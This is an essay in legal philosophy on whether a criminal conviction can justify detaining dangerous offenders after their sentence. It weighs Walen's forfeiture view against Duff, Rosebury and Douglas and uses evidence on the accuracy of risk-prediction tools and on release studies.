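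Both theories would thus leave a dangerous person with no record at liberty for as long as he does nothing. But Slobogin requires less before the state may act, since conduct that makes a crime imminent is enough without a conviction. He also gives the crime itself a smaller role. In his scheme, a conviction makes the offender subject to a system that concentrates on his risk, and the seriousness of the crime affects only the outer limits, whereas in Walen's it determines whether the offender loses the immunity and for how long. The difference may have narrowed, as Slobogin (2024) combines preventive justice with limiting retributivism, the view that desert fixes a range of sentences and that risk may decide the term within it.

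### Citizens and enemies

Slobogin's safeguards would not satisfy Duff, who objects to detention after punishment even when the forecast is sound. On the usual liberal view, an offender who has served his sentence owes nothing more for his crime and returns to ordinary life, and his fellow citizens must trust him again. Duff calls punishment a partly ritual process of reparation, and thinks people must treat an offender who has completed it as if he had reformed, although this will often be a pretence.

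Conditions on release, such as reporting to the police or wearing an electronic tag, limit this trust, but detention contradicts it. In Duff's view, a state that keeps a man locked up after his punishment is telling him that it does not trust him at all, and is treating him as "a continuing enemy whom we detain for our own protection". He thinks nobody can say this to a fellow citizen. The contrast between citizen and enemy matters so much to Duff because he sees criminal law, in *A Criminal Law for Citizens*, as a law that citizens impose on themselves, and one that should treat the people it punishes with the respect due to citizens.

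Duff, citing Jakobs, compares preventive detention to holding prisoners of war. An army holds captured soldiers because it assumes that they would start fighting again. If people who commit certain crimes made themselves enemies in a "war on crime", the state could hold them for the same reason, although this war has no end in sight. Duff thinks we should question whether these crimes do make people enemies. He also points out that the way a state punishes people, or treats them afterwards, may be part of the reason they reoffend. Where it is, he argues, the whole community should be more willing to accept the risk and should try to fix what caused it. This complicates Walen's timeline, because if ten years in a violent prison have made the robber more dangerous, the state may detain him in the eleventh year for a danger it helped to create.

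Duff allows that detention after punishment might sometimes be justifiable as an emergency measure, though it would infringe the detained person's rights. He and Walen could therefore agree to keep the same dangerous man in custody and still disagree about whether the state had wronged him. For Duff, the state would have infringed the man's right to be presumed innocent of future crimes. By the reasoning Duff applies to detention before trial, it would also owe the man an apologetic explanation and compensation. For Walen, the man would have already lost that presumption, so detaining him would not infringe it.

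Extreme crimes make Duff less certain. While he was writing, a Norwegian court gave its judgment on Anders Breivik, who had killed 77 people. The court found him sane and sentenced him to 21 years, with a punitive part of at least ten years and the possibility of preventive detention after that if he was still dangerous. Duff wonders whether anyone can expect Norwegians to say that Breivik remains a citizen whom they must restore to civic life once he has served his sentence. He also asks how Breivik could live among them again if he ever came to understand what he had done. Duff answers neither question. He also leaves open whether some crimes or criminal careers are so terrible that the people responsible have excluded themselves from the political community, though he insists that any such cases are rare. He had already written about dangerous offenders in a 1998 essay, *Dangerousness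 and Citizenship*. He sees a similar difficulty in detention before trial, where citizens must also decide how much risk to bear for the sake of the presumption.

Duff's framework makes Breivik's case harder than it needs to be. Under it, either Breivik is a citizen, and the state must release him at the end of his punishment unless it declares an emergency, or he has put himself outside the community altogether. The lost status view offers another possibility. Breivik could remain a citizen, with a citizen's rights in court and duty to answer for his crimes, but lose one protection for a very long time, so Norwegians would not have to call him an enemy to keep him confined.

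Walen can also draw on several of Duff's concessions. Duff accepts that a state may exclude people from ordinary civic life as punishment for a past crime, since imprisonment does this. In his reply to critics, he denies that offenders have any right to be treated as innocent once the state has duly proved their guilt. He also suggests that if people persist in seriously harmful crimes, the rest of us may be justified in giving them only "a highly conditional trust" until they show that they are trustworthy again. But he requires any such measure to be a proportionate punishment for the crime, not merely a precaution. Walen's 2011 argument is designed to meet this requirement, since the court imposes the loss of the presumption for proven crimes, and the length of the loss depends on how serious they were.

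The idea that people can make themselves liable to prevention by their own conduct is familiar from self-defence. Ferzan describes an aggressor who points a gun at someone and announces that he will kill him. If the victim uses force first, the aggressor cannot complain that the bullet might have missed or that he might have changed his mind. By choosing to present himself as a threat, he has given up his complaint against being stopped. Ferzan contrasts him with a man who has been pushed down a well and will crush the person at the bottom unless that person kills him first. The falling man has done nothing to give up his right to life. She concludes that a state can restrain a person based on a prediction and still respect his agency, if he has acted on a culpable intention to cause harm or to risk it unjustifiably.

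This only partly supports Walen. Ferzan's aggressor is still trying to carry out his plan, and in the preventive system she proposes, supervision must stop once he shows that he no longer has the wrongful intention. Walen's robber may have no criminal plan in his eleventh year. His robberies were attacks on other people and are long over, and the state fears crimes he has not yet decided to commit. The comparison shows that people can lose a protection through what they do, but not that the loss can continue for years after they stop.

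Duff could also reply that his concessions do not extend to detention. A doctor under supervision after a serious mistake, or an offender on probation, still lives among other people, who trust him to keep to his conditions. A man in preventive detention is not trusted at all. Neither is a prisoner in the fifth year of his punishment, and Duff does not object to that, but the prisoner is there because of what he did. The man in his eleventh year lost the immunity because of a past crime, but the immediate reason for his detention is a prediction. Duff would say that the state is still treating a responsible citizen as a danger to be contained.

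Walen therefore makes a stronger case for removing the immunity than for the detention that may follow. He could strengthen his position by borrowing Slobogin's rule about the least drastic means. The state would have to try supervision first, and could detain the robber only if no workable conditions would make him safe enough. Most offenders who had lost the immunity would then receive the conditional trust that Duff is prepared to consider. Duff would still ask how the loss can be a proportionate punishment when the robber has already served the ten years in prison that his crimes deserved.

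## Whether the loss is punishment or forfeiture

Walen has given two answers to Duff's question. In 2011 he argued that the robber deserves both the prison term and the loss of the immunity, as parts of one punishment. In the 2026 book, the robber forfeits the presumption by breaking the law, rather than losing it as a punishment. If he is dangerous, the state may then confine him to protect other people, separately from his criminal sentence.

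Walen uses the word "forfeit" in both accounts. In 2011, desert was the reason an offender could forfeit something, whereas in the book forfeiture is a reason in its own right. Desert comes with a limit, so anyone who stops relying on it has to find a limit somewhere else.

### The four grounds and penal law

An abstract of Alec Walen's book, in the Oxford Law Faculty's *Discussion of Alec Walen's Punishment, Penalty and Incapacitation*, sets out his new position, which gives four grounds for restricting a particular person's liberty. The most familiar is deserved punishment. Another is an enforceable duty to restrict oneself, which most naturally applies to someone with a dangerous infection. She ought to stay at home, and the state may keep her there if she will not. A third is lack of accountability, which covers civil commitment and, in Walen's earlier work, the detention of prisoners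 of war.

The remaining ground is forfeiture, and a person can forfeit two different things. Forfeiting the right not to suffer a serious penalty is the basis of what Walen calls penal law. Forfeiting the presumption of law-abidingness may make it fair to confine a person who is dangerous, but this confinement belongs to neither criminal law nor penal law. Walen now holds that incapacitation (making someone unable to offend) can be at most a secondary benefit of punishments and penalties, though in 2011 Walen argued that retributivism could be mixed with a concern for preventing future harm.

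According to Rutgers Law's *New Book*, an announcement from Walen's university, each ground has its own limits, and many states blur the boundaries between them. For example, a state might justify a long confinement by the gravity of a man's crime, then justify denying him the protections of a criminal trial by saying the confinement is only preventive.

Walen worked out the idea of penal law between the article and the book, to deal with offences such as owning a gun without a licence. Suppose a careful woman keeps an unlicensed gun at home. She wrongs her fellow citizens a little, because they are entitled to some assurance that gun owners are safe, but she has not endangered anyone. If her punishment has to match that small wrong, it will be too light to keep guns away from people who would misuse them. Walen therefore allows the state to add a penalty. She does not deserve it, but she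 has forfeited her right against it if three conditions hold:

- she had a fair opportunity to avoid the penalty;
- the penalty strikes a fair balance between her interests and the public's;
- it does not undermine the fairness of the criminal justice system as a whole.

Under the last condition, for instance, the state may not treat her more harshly than someone who recklessly endangers another person with a gun. The first condition rules out penalties for people who took every care. In an early case, the United States Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed up to five years in prison for selling opium or coca products without the proper form. The Court's reasoning would have covered a seller whose supplier had wrongly assured him that the product contained neither drug. Walen thinks penalising such a seller is plainly unjust.

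A penalty differs from preventive detention. The gun owner serves it because of what she did, and it ends on a fixed date whether or not she is dangerous. But Walen's account of penal law shows how, in his view, a person can lose a right through a responsible choice without deserving to lose it, and how fairness might limit the loss.

### Detention as part of a deserved punishment

*Lifting the Cloak* (2011), by the American legal philosopher Douglas Husak, supports the 2011 version. Husak agrees with other critics that existing systems of preventive detention flagrantly disregard legality and desert, but he thinks the more sweeping objections rest on doctrines of criminal theory that people accept too uncritically. Once we re-examine those doctrines, he argues, it is hard to find a serious objection of principle to preventive detention that does not count equally against state punishment.

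Ordinary punishment is already partly meant to prevent future crime. Many people who think the state may punish only the guilty also think it would have little reason to run prisons that prevented no crime. On this mixed view, guilt makes punishment permissible, and prevention is much of its purpose. Removing the robber's immunity fits this view, because he deserves to lose it and the loss helps to protect others.

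It is hard to decide how severe a punishment the loss is. If the robberies merit exactly ten years in prison, any punishment beyond those ten years is more than the robber deserves. So Walen has to say that the robberies merit more punishment than ten years in prison, and that the court has imposed the rest in a different form. Courts often do something similar when they combine a prison term with a fine. But Walen then needs a way to work out how many years without the immunity are equivalent to a year in prison.

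Suppose two men commit equally serious robberies, and each deserves the equivalent of twelve years in prison. The court removes each man's immunity for eight years after his release. The first man has a 5 per cent chance of spending those eight years in detention and the second has a 90 per cent chance, so their expected detention is 0.4 years and 7.2 years. If the court counts this expected detention towards the twelve years, it should send the first man to prison for 11.6 years and the second for 4.8, which gives the second man a much shorter prison term because he is more dangerous. If the court instead gives both men the same prison term, the second will probably be locked up for far longer for the same crime, because his risk adds years of confinement to a punishment that was already as severe as he deserved.

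Walen's best reply is that the loss of the immunity is punishment but the detention that may follow is not. Both robbers then receive the same punishment, just as two motorists do when a court bans them from driving for a year, even if one drives a taxi for a living. But the taxi driver's extra hardship comes from his circumstances, while the second robber's comes from officials who decide to lock him up. And if detention is not part of the punishment, what the robber deserves cannot justify it. The reply therefore brings Walen close to his later position.

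Castro, Rubel and Schwartz argue in *Does predictive sentencing make sense?* that no plausible theory of punishment supports a cruder practice, in which courts lengthen prison sentences when a predictive system forecasts a higher likelihood of reoffending or rearrest. Walen's proposal differs because the forecast does not affect how long the robber lacks the immunity, though it has a large effect on how long he spends locked up.

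Hoskins (2019), in *Against Incapacitative Punishment*, opposes using punishment to incapacitate people. One reason to keep the two separate is that a court that punishes a man condemns him for something he did, and he can come to accept that he deserved it. He cannot accept blame for a crime he has not committed and may never commit. If a single period of confinement is meant both to give him what he deserves and to protect his neighbours, he cannot know when he has served the part he deserves.

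### Whether forfeiture explains anything

If detention is not punishment, the court no longer has to decide how much of it a crime deserves, but the case for detention then depends much more on forfeiture. Rosebury, in *The Theory of the Offender's Forfeited Right*, doubts that forfeiture can justify anything. He argues that saying someone has forfeited a right often only restates the conclusion that the state may act against them. In 2007 a Florida judge told a convicted man, Blaine Ross, that he had forfeited his right to live. This may have meant only that Florida law allowed the state to execute him. Similarly, we could say that someone who begins to earn enough to pay income tax has forfeited a right to keep all her income, but that would not explain why the government may tax her.

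The same objection applies to Walen. Saying that the robber has forfeited his immunity might mean only that the state may detain him if he is dangerous, which is what Walen needs to prove.

Rosebury distinguishes an "aggressive" use of forfeiture, in which the forfeited right is itself the justification for punishing someone, from a "defensive" use, in which the reason to punish is something else, such as deterrence, and forfeiture only explains why the punishment does not violate the offender's rights. *Rights Forfeiture theory*, an Oxford Handbook chapter, defends forfeiture on the ground that retributivism and deterrence theory can identify good things that punishment might achieve, but only forfeiture shows why harsh treatment does not violate the wrongdoer's rights. Walen's argument for detention is also defensive, since the reason to detain the robber is to protect the public. Rosebury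 thinks the defensive use is not enough either, because it still depends on some account of why wrongdoing makes a person lose the right.

Walen has such an account, and in one respect it is better than most. In it, an offender loses a protection because he broke the law, not because of the particular harm he did. It is easy to see why someone who breaks any law might lose the presumption that he will obey the law. Many other forfeiture theorists say that offenders lose rights corresponding to the ones they violated. Rosebury shows how badly this works for crimes such as fraud, rape and child abuse, where taking the same right from the offender would make no sense. It also works badly for an atheist who destroys a believer's holy book, because he will not mind losing his own freedom of worship.

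This does not explain why only some crimes should remove the presumption, or why the robber should lose it for eighteen years and not three. The book's abstract refers simply to "lawbreaking actions", which would include shoplifting. In 2011 Walen relied on desert to answer both questions. He cannot replace it with the claim that serious crimes are better evidence of danger and that this evidence weakens with time, because he does not allow evidence of danger to remove the presumption.

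He could borrow the three conditions from penal law. Nearly everyone can avoid committing armed robbery, so people have a fair opportunity to keep the immunity. The public has a strong interest in stopping a dangerous robber, but its interest in stopping a shoplifter is too weak to justify exposing him to years of detention. And the system would be unfair if the state removed the immunity for longer after a robbery than after a murder. These conditions help rank the losses for different crimes, but they don't help decide how long each loss should last. A state could still remove the immunity for thirty years after a robbery and for life after a murder. Whether thirty years is a fair balance would depend partly on how much weight the public's safety should have, and a frightened public may give it a great deal. Desert is vague too, but a court applying it would at least have to consider the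 robbery rather than the public's fear.

The source of the presumption also poses a difficulty. If society grants people a right on condition that they behave well, they could forfeit it by behaving badly. Rosebury objects that one such theory, by the philosopher A. H. Goldman, seems to make people ends in themselves only while they comply. If people instead have the right because they are human, it is hard to see how they could lose it without ceasing to be human. John Locke came close to accepting this conclusion when he compared an aggressor to a "wild beast".

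Walen holds that the offender is still a free and responsible agent, so he cannot follow Locke. He has to say that agency entitles everyone to be trusted at first, but does not entitle anyone to renewed trust straight after a grave betrayal. This seems right among friends. It is less obviously right for a state's duty to presume that people will obey the law, since Walen also says that nobody has to earn that presumption.

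Rosebury finds some sense in forfeiture, as the thought that an offender cannot reasonably complain when others violate rights that he has violated, but he adds that this does not justify punishing the offender. Walen could reply that the offender's dangerousness is the missing justification. But on Rosebury's reading, a robber who has never locked anyone up for what they might do could still complain when the state does it to him.

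### Losing an immunity instead of a claim

The unilateral authority theory of punishment offers a different explanation of forfeiture, with a structure close to Walen's. On many forfeiture theories, a wrongdoer loses his claim against punishment when he commits the crime. It is then hard to explain why his neighbours may not punish him on the spot. On the unilateral authority theory, he keeps the claim but loses his immunity to having someone remove it. In a society with courts, the state has the power to remove the claim, and does so when it convicts and sentences him, so nobody may punish him before then.

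The explanation starts from ordinary dealings, in which someone who wants another person's car has to agree terms with the owner and can walk away if the price is too high. A thief disregards the owner's authority to negotiate those terms, and so loses his own right to negotiate or refuse them. The owner, or the state on the owner's behalf, may then decide alone what to impose on him in return. The account identifies something about the theft that could explain why the thief loses his protection, so it does more than restate the conclusion.

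One objection is that the victim could set the offender's loss as high as she liked. A woman may refuse to let a stranger pinch her for less than a million pounds, but if he pinches her anyway, she surely may not take a million pounds from him. The theory can limit the loss according to how culpable the offender was. Two further limits are the separate principle that everyone must treat wrongdoers humanely and the rule of law, which requires the state to replace the victim's discretion with a published and consistent scale of punishments. But these two limits come from outside the theory, so it has much the same trouble as Walen's in explaining on its own how large the loss should be.

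A wrongdoer loses a broader immunity on this theory than on Walen's, because the state may use its power for many purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence. The theory therefore allows the state to confine someone for public safety. But detention after a sentence raises a problem. If the state sets the consequences of the robberies at ten years in prison and the robber serves them, detaining him in the eleventh year looks like adding a consequence after he has served his sentence. The state could avoid this by setting all the consequences at the start, as ten years in prison and eight further years in which it may detain him if he is dangerous.

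### The sentence and the conditions of detention

Walen's two versions also have different practical consequences. He might resist some of these, which are inferences from the two justifications.

If the loss of the immunity is a punishment, a court has to impose it for a stated period when it sentences the robber, because officials may not carry out a punishment that no court has ordered. If it is a forfeiture, the robber loses the immunity by committing the robberies, and the court only has to recognise the loss. There are still good reasons to make the court announce it. Someone has to establish that he committed the robberies, and a criminal trial is the obvious place to do so. Walen also thinks that a judge who penalises someone without finding them guilty of a crime should say so openly, and a man who may face detention ten years later has at least as strong a claim to be told.

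Suppose the court did not mention the immunity, and in the ninth year of the sentence prison staff become convinced that the robber is still dangerous. On the punishment version, the state can no longer remove the immunity, because that would add to his punishment when he has committed no new crime. On the forfeiture version, the state could say it is adding nothing, since he lost the presumption when he committed the robberies. This argument is stronger if the law at the time warned robbers about the loss. If the legislature passed the law afterwards, the robber had no fair opportunity to avoid losing the immunity, and by the standard Walen applies to penalties, the state should not detain him. A government might answer that forfeiture is a moral fact that does not depend on legislation. That would make the forfeiture version dangerously easy to apply to people already in prison. German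 courts and the European Court of Human Rights have had to rule on detention imposed after the original sentence.

The conditions of confinement should also change after the tenth year. On the forfeiture version, the robber has lost his immunity to detention but keeps his claims to family visits, privacy and worthwhile work. The state may restrict these only as far as security requires. The punishment version gives a less definite answer. If detention is part of the punishment, the state may perhaps keep him in an ordinary prison. If only the loss of the immunity is punishment, as Walen needs to say in the case of the two robbers, the robber's detention should be no harsher than under the forfeiture version.

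Walen points out that prisoners of war can lose their liberty for as long as many criminals, but know that nobody is condemning them. He admits he has no data, but he thinks people care about the reason for their treatment as well as the treatment itself. Douglas observes that people sometimes mistake preventive detention for official moral condemnation. This mistake is more likely if the robber spends his eleventh year in the same cell, under the same rules, as his tenth.

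## Why a conviction should matter if the danger is the same

When the robber finishes his ten years in prison, experts put the chance that he will commit another armed robbery within five years at 40 per cent. They give the same figure for his neighbour, who has no criminal record. The estimates are equally well founded, and potential victims have equal reason to fear either man. Under the conviction condition, the state may be able to detain the robber but not the neighbour.

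A shopkeeper who later faces the neighbour's gun could fairly ask why the robber could be detained and the neighbour could not, if both were equally dangerous. One answer is that a criminal record helps to predict who is dangerous, because people who have committed serious crimes are more likely than others to commit them in future. Another is that the robber's crimes have weakened his objection to being detained, while the neighbour has done nothing to weaken his.

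The evidential answer cannot justify treating these two men differently, because the robber's 40 per cent already takes his record into account. Treating the record as further evidence of danger would count it twice. But the evidential answer is much stronger when states make rules for whole populations, where nobody has matched the risks in advance.

### What a record adds to a forecast

A test that is 70 per cent sensitive and 70 per cent specific flags 70 per cent of the people who will commit a serious violent crime and clears 70 per cent of those who will not. Suppose a state gives this test to 1,000 people who have served sentences for serious crimes and to 100,000 people with no record. Suppose also that the base rate, the proportion of a group who will commit a serious violent crime, is 10 per cent in the first group and 0.1 per cent in the second.

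| | 1,000 offenders | 100,000 others |
|---|---|---|
| People who will offend | 100 | 100 |
| People who will not | 900 | 99,900 |
| Correctly flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Wrongly flagged | 270 | 29,970 |
| Total flagged | 340 | 30,040 |
| Share of those flagged who will offend | 21% | 0.23% |

The test finds 70 future offenders in each group. To stop them, the state would have to detain about five people per future offender in the first group and about 429 in the second. To match the first group's ratio among people with no record, the test could wrongly flag only 270 of the 99,900 who will not offend, which is a specificity of about 99.7 per cent.

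Before the test, the odds that someone in the first group will offend are 1 to 9. A positive result multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which gives 7 to 27. In the second group the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same result raises them only to 7 to 2,997. The groups' starting odds differ by a factor of 111, so in this example the state learns far more from the record than from the test.

This is a good practical reason to confine forecasts to people with convictions, but it makes a conviction matter only as a sign of a high base rate, and there may be other signs. If researchers found that 10 per cent of the men in a certain gang would commit a serious violent crime, the figures for gang members with no record would be the same as for the offenders. On the evidential answer, the state would then have as much reason to detain those gang members as the offenders.

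A conviction can also be a poor sign of danger. *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model* (Farina, Lavazza and Levin, 2023) describes Vitaly Kaloev, an architect whose family died when two aircraft collided over Germany. In 2004 he killed the air traffic controller he blamed for their deaths. He had no criminal record that could have warned anyone, and he never committed another crime after his release.

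### How accurate the forecasts are

Real tools for predicting violence are more sensitive than the invented test, but less specific. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined results for nine widely used tools, covering 24,847 people in 13 countries. Some tools calculate a risk from a fixed list of factors, while others guide a professional's judgement. When everyone rated at moderate or high risk was counted as flagged, the tools for violence flagged 92 per cent of the people who went on to be violent, but cleared only 36 per cent of those who did not.

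In the typical sample, 41 per cent of the people flagged for violence went on to commit it. For sexual offending the figure was 23 per cent. These results depend on high base rates, and the median rate of violence in the relevant samples was 32 per cent. If the state in the invented example used a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 668 of the 1,000 offenders, and 92 of those flagged would offend. It would also flag 64,028 of the 100,000 people with no record, of whom 92 would offend.

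The tools are better at identifying people who are safe. Of those rated at low risk, 91 per cent did not go on to be violent. Fazel and colleagues therefore suggest using the tools to screen out low-risk people, and conclude that the evidence does not support deciding detention or release on the tools alone. Screening with a forecast can help an offender who has lost the immunity remain free, but a forecast does much less to justify detaining someone in the first place.

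Researchers often summarise accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The median for the violence tools in 2012 was 0.72, similar to the figures for tools that predict heart disease. But a mistaken forecast of violence can lead to years of detention, which a mistaken forecast of heart disease does not usually do.

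*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies of these tools. In the larger studies by researchers who had not developed the tools, the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Most of the 36 studies did not report how many people the tool had wrongly flagged.

Only two studies checked calibration, meaning whether the predicted number of reoffenders matched the actual number. Both examined Static-99, a tool for assessing the risk of sexual offending. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, it predicted 1.3 times as many, a difference that could have been due to chance. A tool can rank people fairly well and still overestimate everyone's risk, so without evidence of calibration, nobody can be confident that the robber or his neighbour has a 40 per cent risk.

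Newer tools rank people about as well as the older ones. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested one on 1,770 former prisoners and found an AUC of 0.71. A Swedish study, *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences*, tested a tool that updates its forecast as a person's circumstances change. For violent offences, its AUC was 0.76 at the start of the sentence and 0.75 for people who had gone three years without offending. This suggests that forecasts can remain useful as people's lives change, but a man in detention cannot show that he can live outside for three years without offending.

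### People released despite the forecast

Mistaken detentions are hard to learn from. If the state detains a man who would have harmed nobody, officials can believe that detention stopped him from doing harm. Steadman, in *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, points out that the many people wrongly classed as dangerous are therefore rarely noticed. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which courts made states release people, or move them to less secure places, even though experts still thought they were dangerous.

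The best-known study followed *Baxstrom v. Herold*, a 1966 United States Supreme Court decision that forced New York to transfer 967 patients from secure hospitals for the "criminally insane" to ordinary mental hospitals. The patients had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals, and psychiatrists considered them among the most dangerous in the state. Steadman and Joseph Cocozza found that only 20 per cent assaulted anyone over the next four and a half years, even counting assaults that caused no injury.

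This does not show that 80 per cent would have been harmless if released, because only 27 per cent of the patients were living in the community four years after the transfers. About half were in ordinary mental hospitals and 14 per cent had died, *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports. The transfers are therefore strong evidence that most of the patients did not need a maximum-security hospital, but weaker evidence about how they would have behaved in the community. By 1970, 26 of the 967 had returned to the secure hospitals. *Follow-Up on Baxstrom Patients Returned to Hospitals for the Criminally Insane* (1973) found that these patients tended to be younger and to have more serious criminal records, but no factor significantly distinguished them from the rest.

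Steadman and Cocozza also followed defendants whom courts had found unfit to stand trial. Psychiatrists had classed some as dangerous and others as not. Among those who later reached the community, police arrested 13 of the 96 "dangerous" defendants (14 per cent) and 11 of the 70 others (16 per cent) for a violent crime. The psychiatrists' judgements were therefore of no use to the courts. The psychiatrists were not using modern tools, which generally do better than unaided clinical judgement.

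German follow-up studies are closer to the robber's case, because they include prisoners released at the end of their sentences. In *Kriminalprognose und Legalbewährung*, the criminologist Michael Alex reports a University of Bochum study of prisoners whom the authorities had wanted to keep in preventive detention. Prisons or prosecutors thought them highly dangerous, and in many cases expert witnesses agreed. The courts refused, often because the law required new evidence of danger and there was none. The prisoners went free between 2002 and 2009, and the researchers later checked the national register of convictions.

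Of the 121 people who could be assessed, 63 had a new conviction of some kind, but only 19 had committed a serious violent or sexual offence. That is 15.7 per cent, about the rate other research had found among prisoners released in the ordinary way. Detaining all 121 would have prevented the 19 people's offences, which included child sexual abuse, rape and attempted murder. It would also have meant detaining 102 others who, as far as the register shows, did not commit such an offence.

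The register misses crimes that never led to a conviction, so the true figure may be higher. Some of the former prisoners also had to obey conditions after release, and this supervision may have prevented some offences. Smaller German studies that Alex describes are broadly consistent with the Bochum result. One followed 25 people released in similar circumstances for an average of 27 months, and 7 of them received an unsuspended prison sentence of at least a year. In another, experts considered 20 of 32 released patients to be at high risk, but only 5 committed dangerous crimes within six years.

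In *Risikofaktoren für gravierende Rückfalldelinquenz*, Alex compared the 19 serious reoffenders from Bochum with the other 102. The reoffenders differed mainly in their much heavier criminal records, not in their personalities. This supports the claim that past crimes help to predict future ones. But all 121 had criminal records, and the forecasts were still wrong about most of them. The study therefore gives no reason to trust a forecast just because the person has a conviction, and the robber's 40 per cent may well be too high.

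### What the offender can no longer complain of

The status answer does not depend on the quality of forecasts. If a perfectly reliable test showed that both men posed the same risk, the neighbour could still say that he had done nothing to lose the ordinary protection of a responsible adult. The robber could not say this if Walen is right that he lost the presumption of law-abidingness by committing his crimes. He could still complain that the forecast was careless or that supervision would have been enough.

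It is less clear that this difference comes from the conviction. Suppose the neighbour committed the same robberies in the same years, but nobody ever caught him. He showed just as much disrespect for the law, so by Walen's reasoning he deserves the presumption no more than the robber does. If an offender forfeits the presumption by committing the crime, the neighbour has already lost it. If losing it is a punishment, he deserves that punishment even though no court has imposed it. On either account, the moral difference comes from the crime, and the conviction is how the state establishes that the crime took place.

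The conviction is therefore evidence of past guilt, though not of future danger. Criminal courts have developed reasonably good ways of finding out what someone did, and they must not convict unless the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. Nobody can establish what a person will do to the same standard, which is a good reason to make the loss of the immunity depend on a conviction. The condition protects an undetected robber only until the police find enough evidence to prosecute him.

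The robber may resent the undetected neighbour's luck, but this is no reason to release him, just as a murderer cannot demand freedom because other murderers have escaped justice. He has a better complaint if the luck follows a pattern. Police watch some districts more closely than others, so a criminal record partly reflects the level of policing. This problem is probably worse for minor drug offences than for armed robbery, which victims usually report, and that difference supports Walen's restriction of the loss to serious crimes.

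Wrongful convictions are more troubling. An innocent man whom a court convicts of the robberies has shown no disrespect for the law. He has lost his legal protection but not his moral claim to it, so any detention after his prison term adds to the original wrong. The mistaken conviction makes him eligible for detention and also raises his score when experts assess his risk. If he keeps saying that he is innocent, the assessors may conclude that he has not faced up to his crimes. A state that uses the conviction condition should therefore let him challenge the conviction while he is in preventive detention, even after his sentence has ended. Requiring several convictions would make such mistakes rarer, but it would also protect people guilty of one terrible crime from detention.

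A reformed offender raises a different difficulty. The state has no reason to detain him if the experts can see that he has changed, but they may not see it, because some of the facts that raise his score, such as his past convictions, never change. Suppose the robber has sincerely given up crime but still scores 40 per cent. On the lost status view, he still lacks the presumption until his eighteen years are over. This is easier to accept if the loss is a punishment, since a prisoner who reforms early still has to serve his term. If he lost the presumption because of his disrespect for the law, it is harder to see why the loss should outlast the disrespect. Walen's period is best understood as a limit on what the state may do. During that period, the state should still look for signs of change and take them seriously.

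### The comparison with quarantine

Quarantine is a difficult case for anyone who thinks only wrongdoing can make a responsible person liable to detention. Health authorities confine people who have committed no crime and are not to blame for their infection. If this is acceptable, the neighbour's clean record seems less important.

The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso base a theory of criminal justice on this comparison. They believe that nobody has the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment, so a state should confine dangerous offenders for the same reason it isolates carriers of disease. On their view, a conviction can help to show that someone is dangerous, but not that they deserve to lose a protection. Farina and colleagues object that a medical test can show almost with certainty that a patient is no longer infectious, while no test can show when an offender will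 stop being dangerous.

But some quarantines are imprecise. Douglas gives the example of people confined because they live where an epidemic is spreading, even though they have had no close contact with anyone infected. Each of them may be very unlikely to infect anyone.

Douglas asks whether preventive detention is always worse than quarantine in at least one respect. Four of the arguments he considers are about consequences: preventive detention may protect the public less, carry more stigma, make the predictions behind it come true, or add to inequality. He accepts these problems may be more common in preventive detention, but none is unique to it. People with HIV have suffered severe stigma, for example, and a healthy person may catch a disease in quarantine.

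Douglas also rejects the argument from desert, on which Morse relies. A patient in quarantine does not deserve confinement any more than a prisoner deserves extra years after his sentence. Douglas argues that health authorities have to respect desert too, even if only criminal courts have the job of giving people what they deserve. The main reason not to treat people more harshly than they deserve, he says, is to protect innocent people and minor offenders from severe treatment, and this applies to health authorities as well as courts. Health authorities also cannot leave the matter to the courts, which do nothing to make up for undeserved time in quarantine.

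The argument closest to Walen's is that preventive detention fails to respect people as agents who can choose not to offend. Douglas replies that treating people as one might treat dangerous animals need not be disrespectful, since we do this to drivers when we put up motorway barriers. A state that detains a woman and also offers her talking therapy plainly thinks she can respond to reasons. The state does predict that she will act wrongly, but a tax authority makes the same kind of prediction about the very rich when it closes loopholes they use, and Douglas doubts that this disrespects them. He also cannot see why leading to serious harm would make such a prediction disrespectful.

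Walen can reply that the presumption of law-abidingness restricts what officials do, not what they believe. Closing a loophole takes nothing the rich had a right to keep, whereas detaining the neighbour takes away his liberty. The seriousness of the harm matters because the presumption exists to protect that liberty, whether or not the official's prediction is insulting.

One of Douglas's suggestions also partly supports the conviction condition. He thinks a prediction may be disrespectful when it rests on facts for which the person is not responsible, such as age and sex. A prediction based on past crimes avoids this objection, but so does one based on a plan the person has announced, so avoiding it does not always require a conviction. Tools that include age and sex are also partly open to the objection, even when they assess someone with a long record.

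Douglas assumes that people in preventive detention have the same rights as people in quarantine, with the same force, and sets aside the possibility that offenders have forfeited some of theirs. This assumption helps his opponents, who claim that preventive detention is worse than quarantine, because forfeiture would make that claim harder to defend. But it also means that he does not test the lost status view, so Walen can accept all of Douglas's arguments and still say that the robber has lost a protection that the neighbour keeps.

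Without forfeiture, Douglas's conclusions make it harder to explain why the neighbour should stay free. He does not argue for detaining people with no record, since he defines preventive detention as something done to offenders. Anyone who used the comparison with quarantine to defend such detention would also have to accept the safeguards of quarantine. The confinement should be as mild as possible, and the state should perhaps pay compensation. At the end of his chapter, Douglas returns to forfeiture and notes that offenders' crimes may weaken their claim to such treatment. If he is right, the conviction could affect how the state must treat the two men even if it were allowed to detain both.

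### The duty to accept restrictions

Walen can justify quarantine by appealing to a duty to restrict oneself, without relying on forfeiture. A woman with a dangerous infection can avoid harming others only by keeping away from them, so when the state isolates her, it makes her do what she already ought to do.

The neighbour has a duty not to rob anyone, but he can fulfil it while walking down a busy street. He therefore has no duty to shut himself away, and the state cannot justify locking him up as a way of enforcing one. This difference between him and an infected person would remain even if forecasts of robbery became as accurate as tests for infection.

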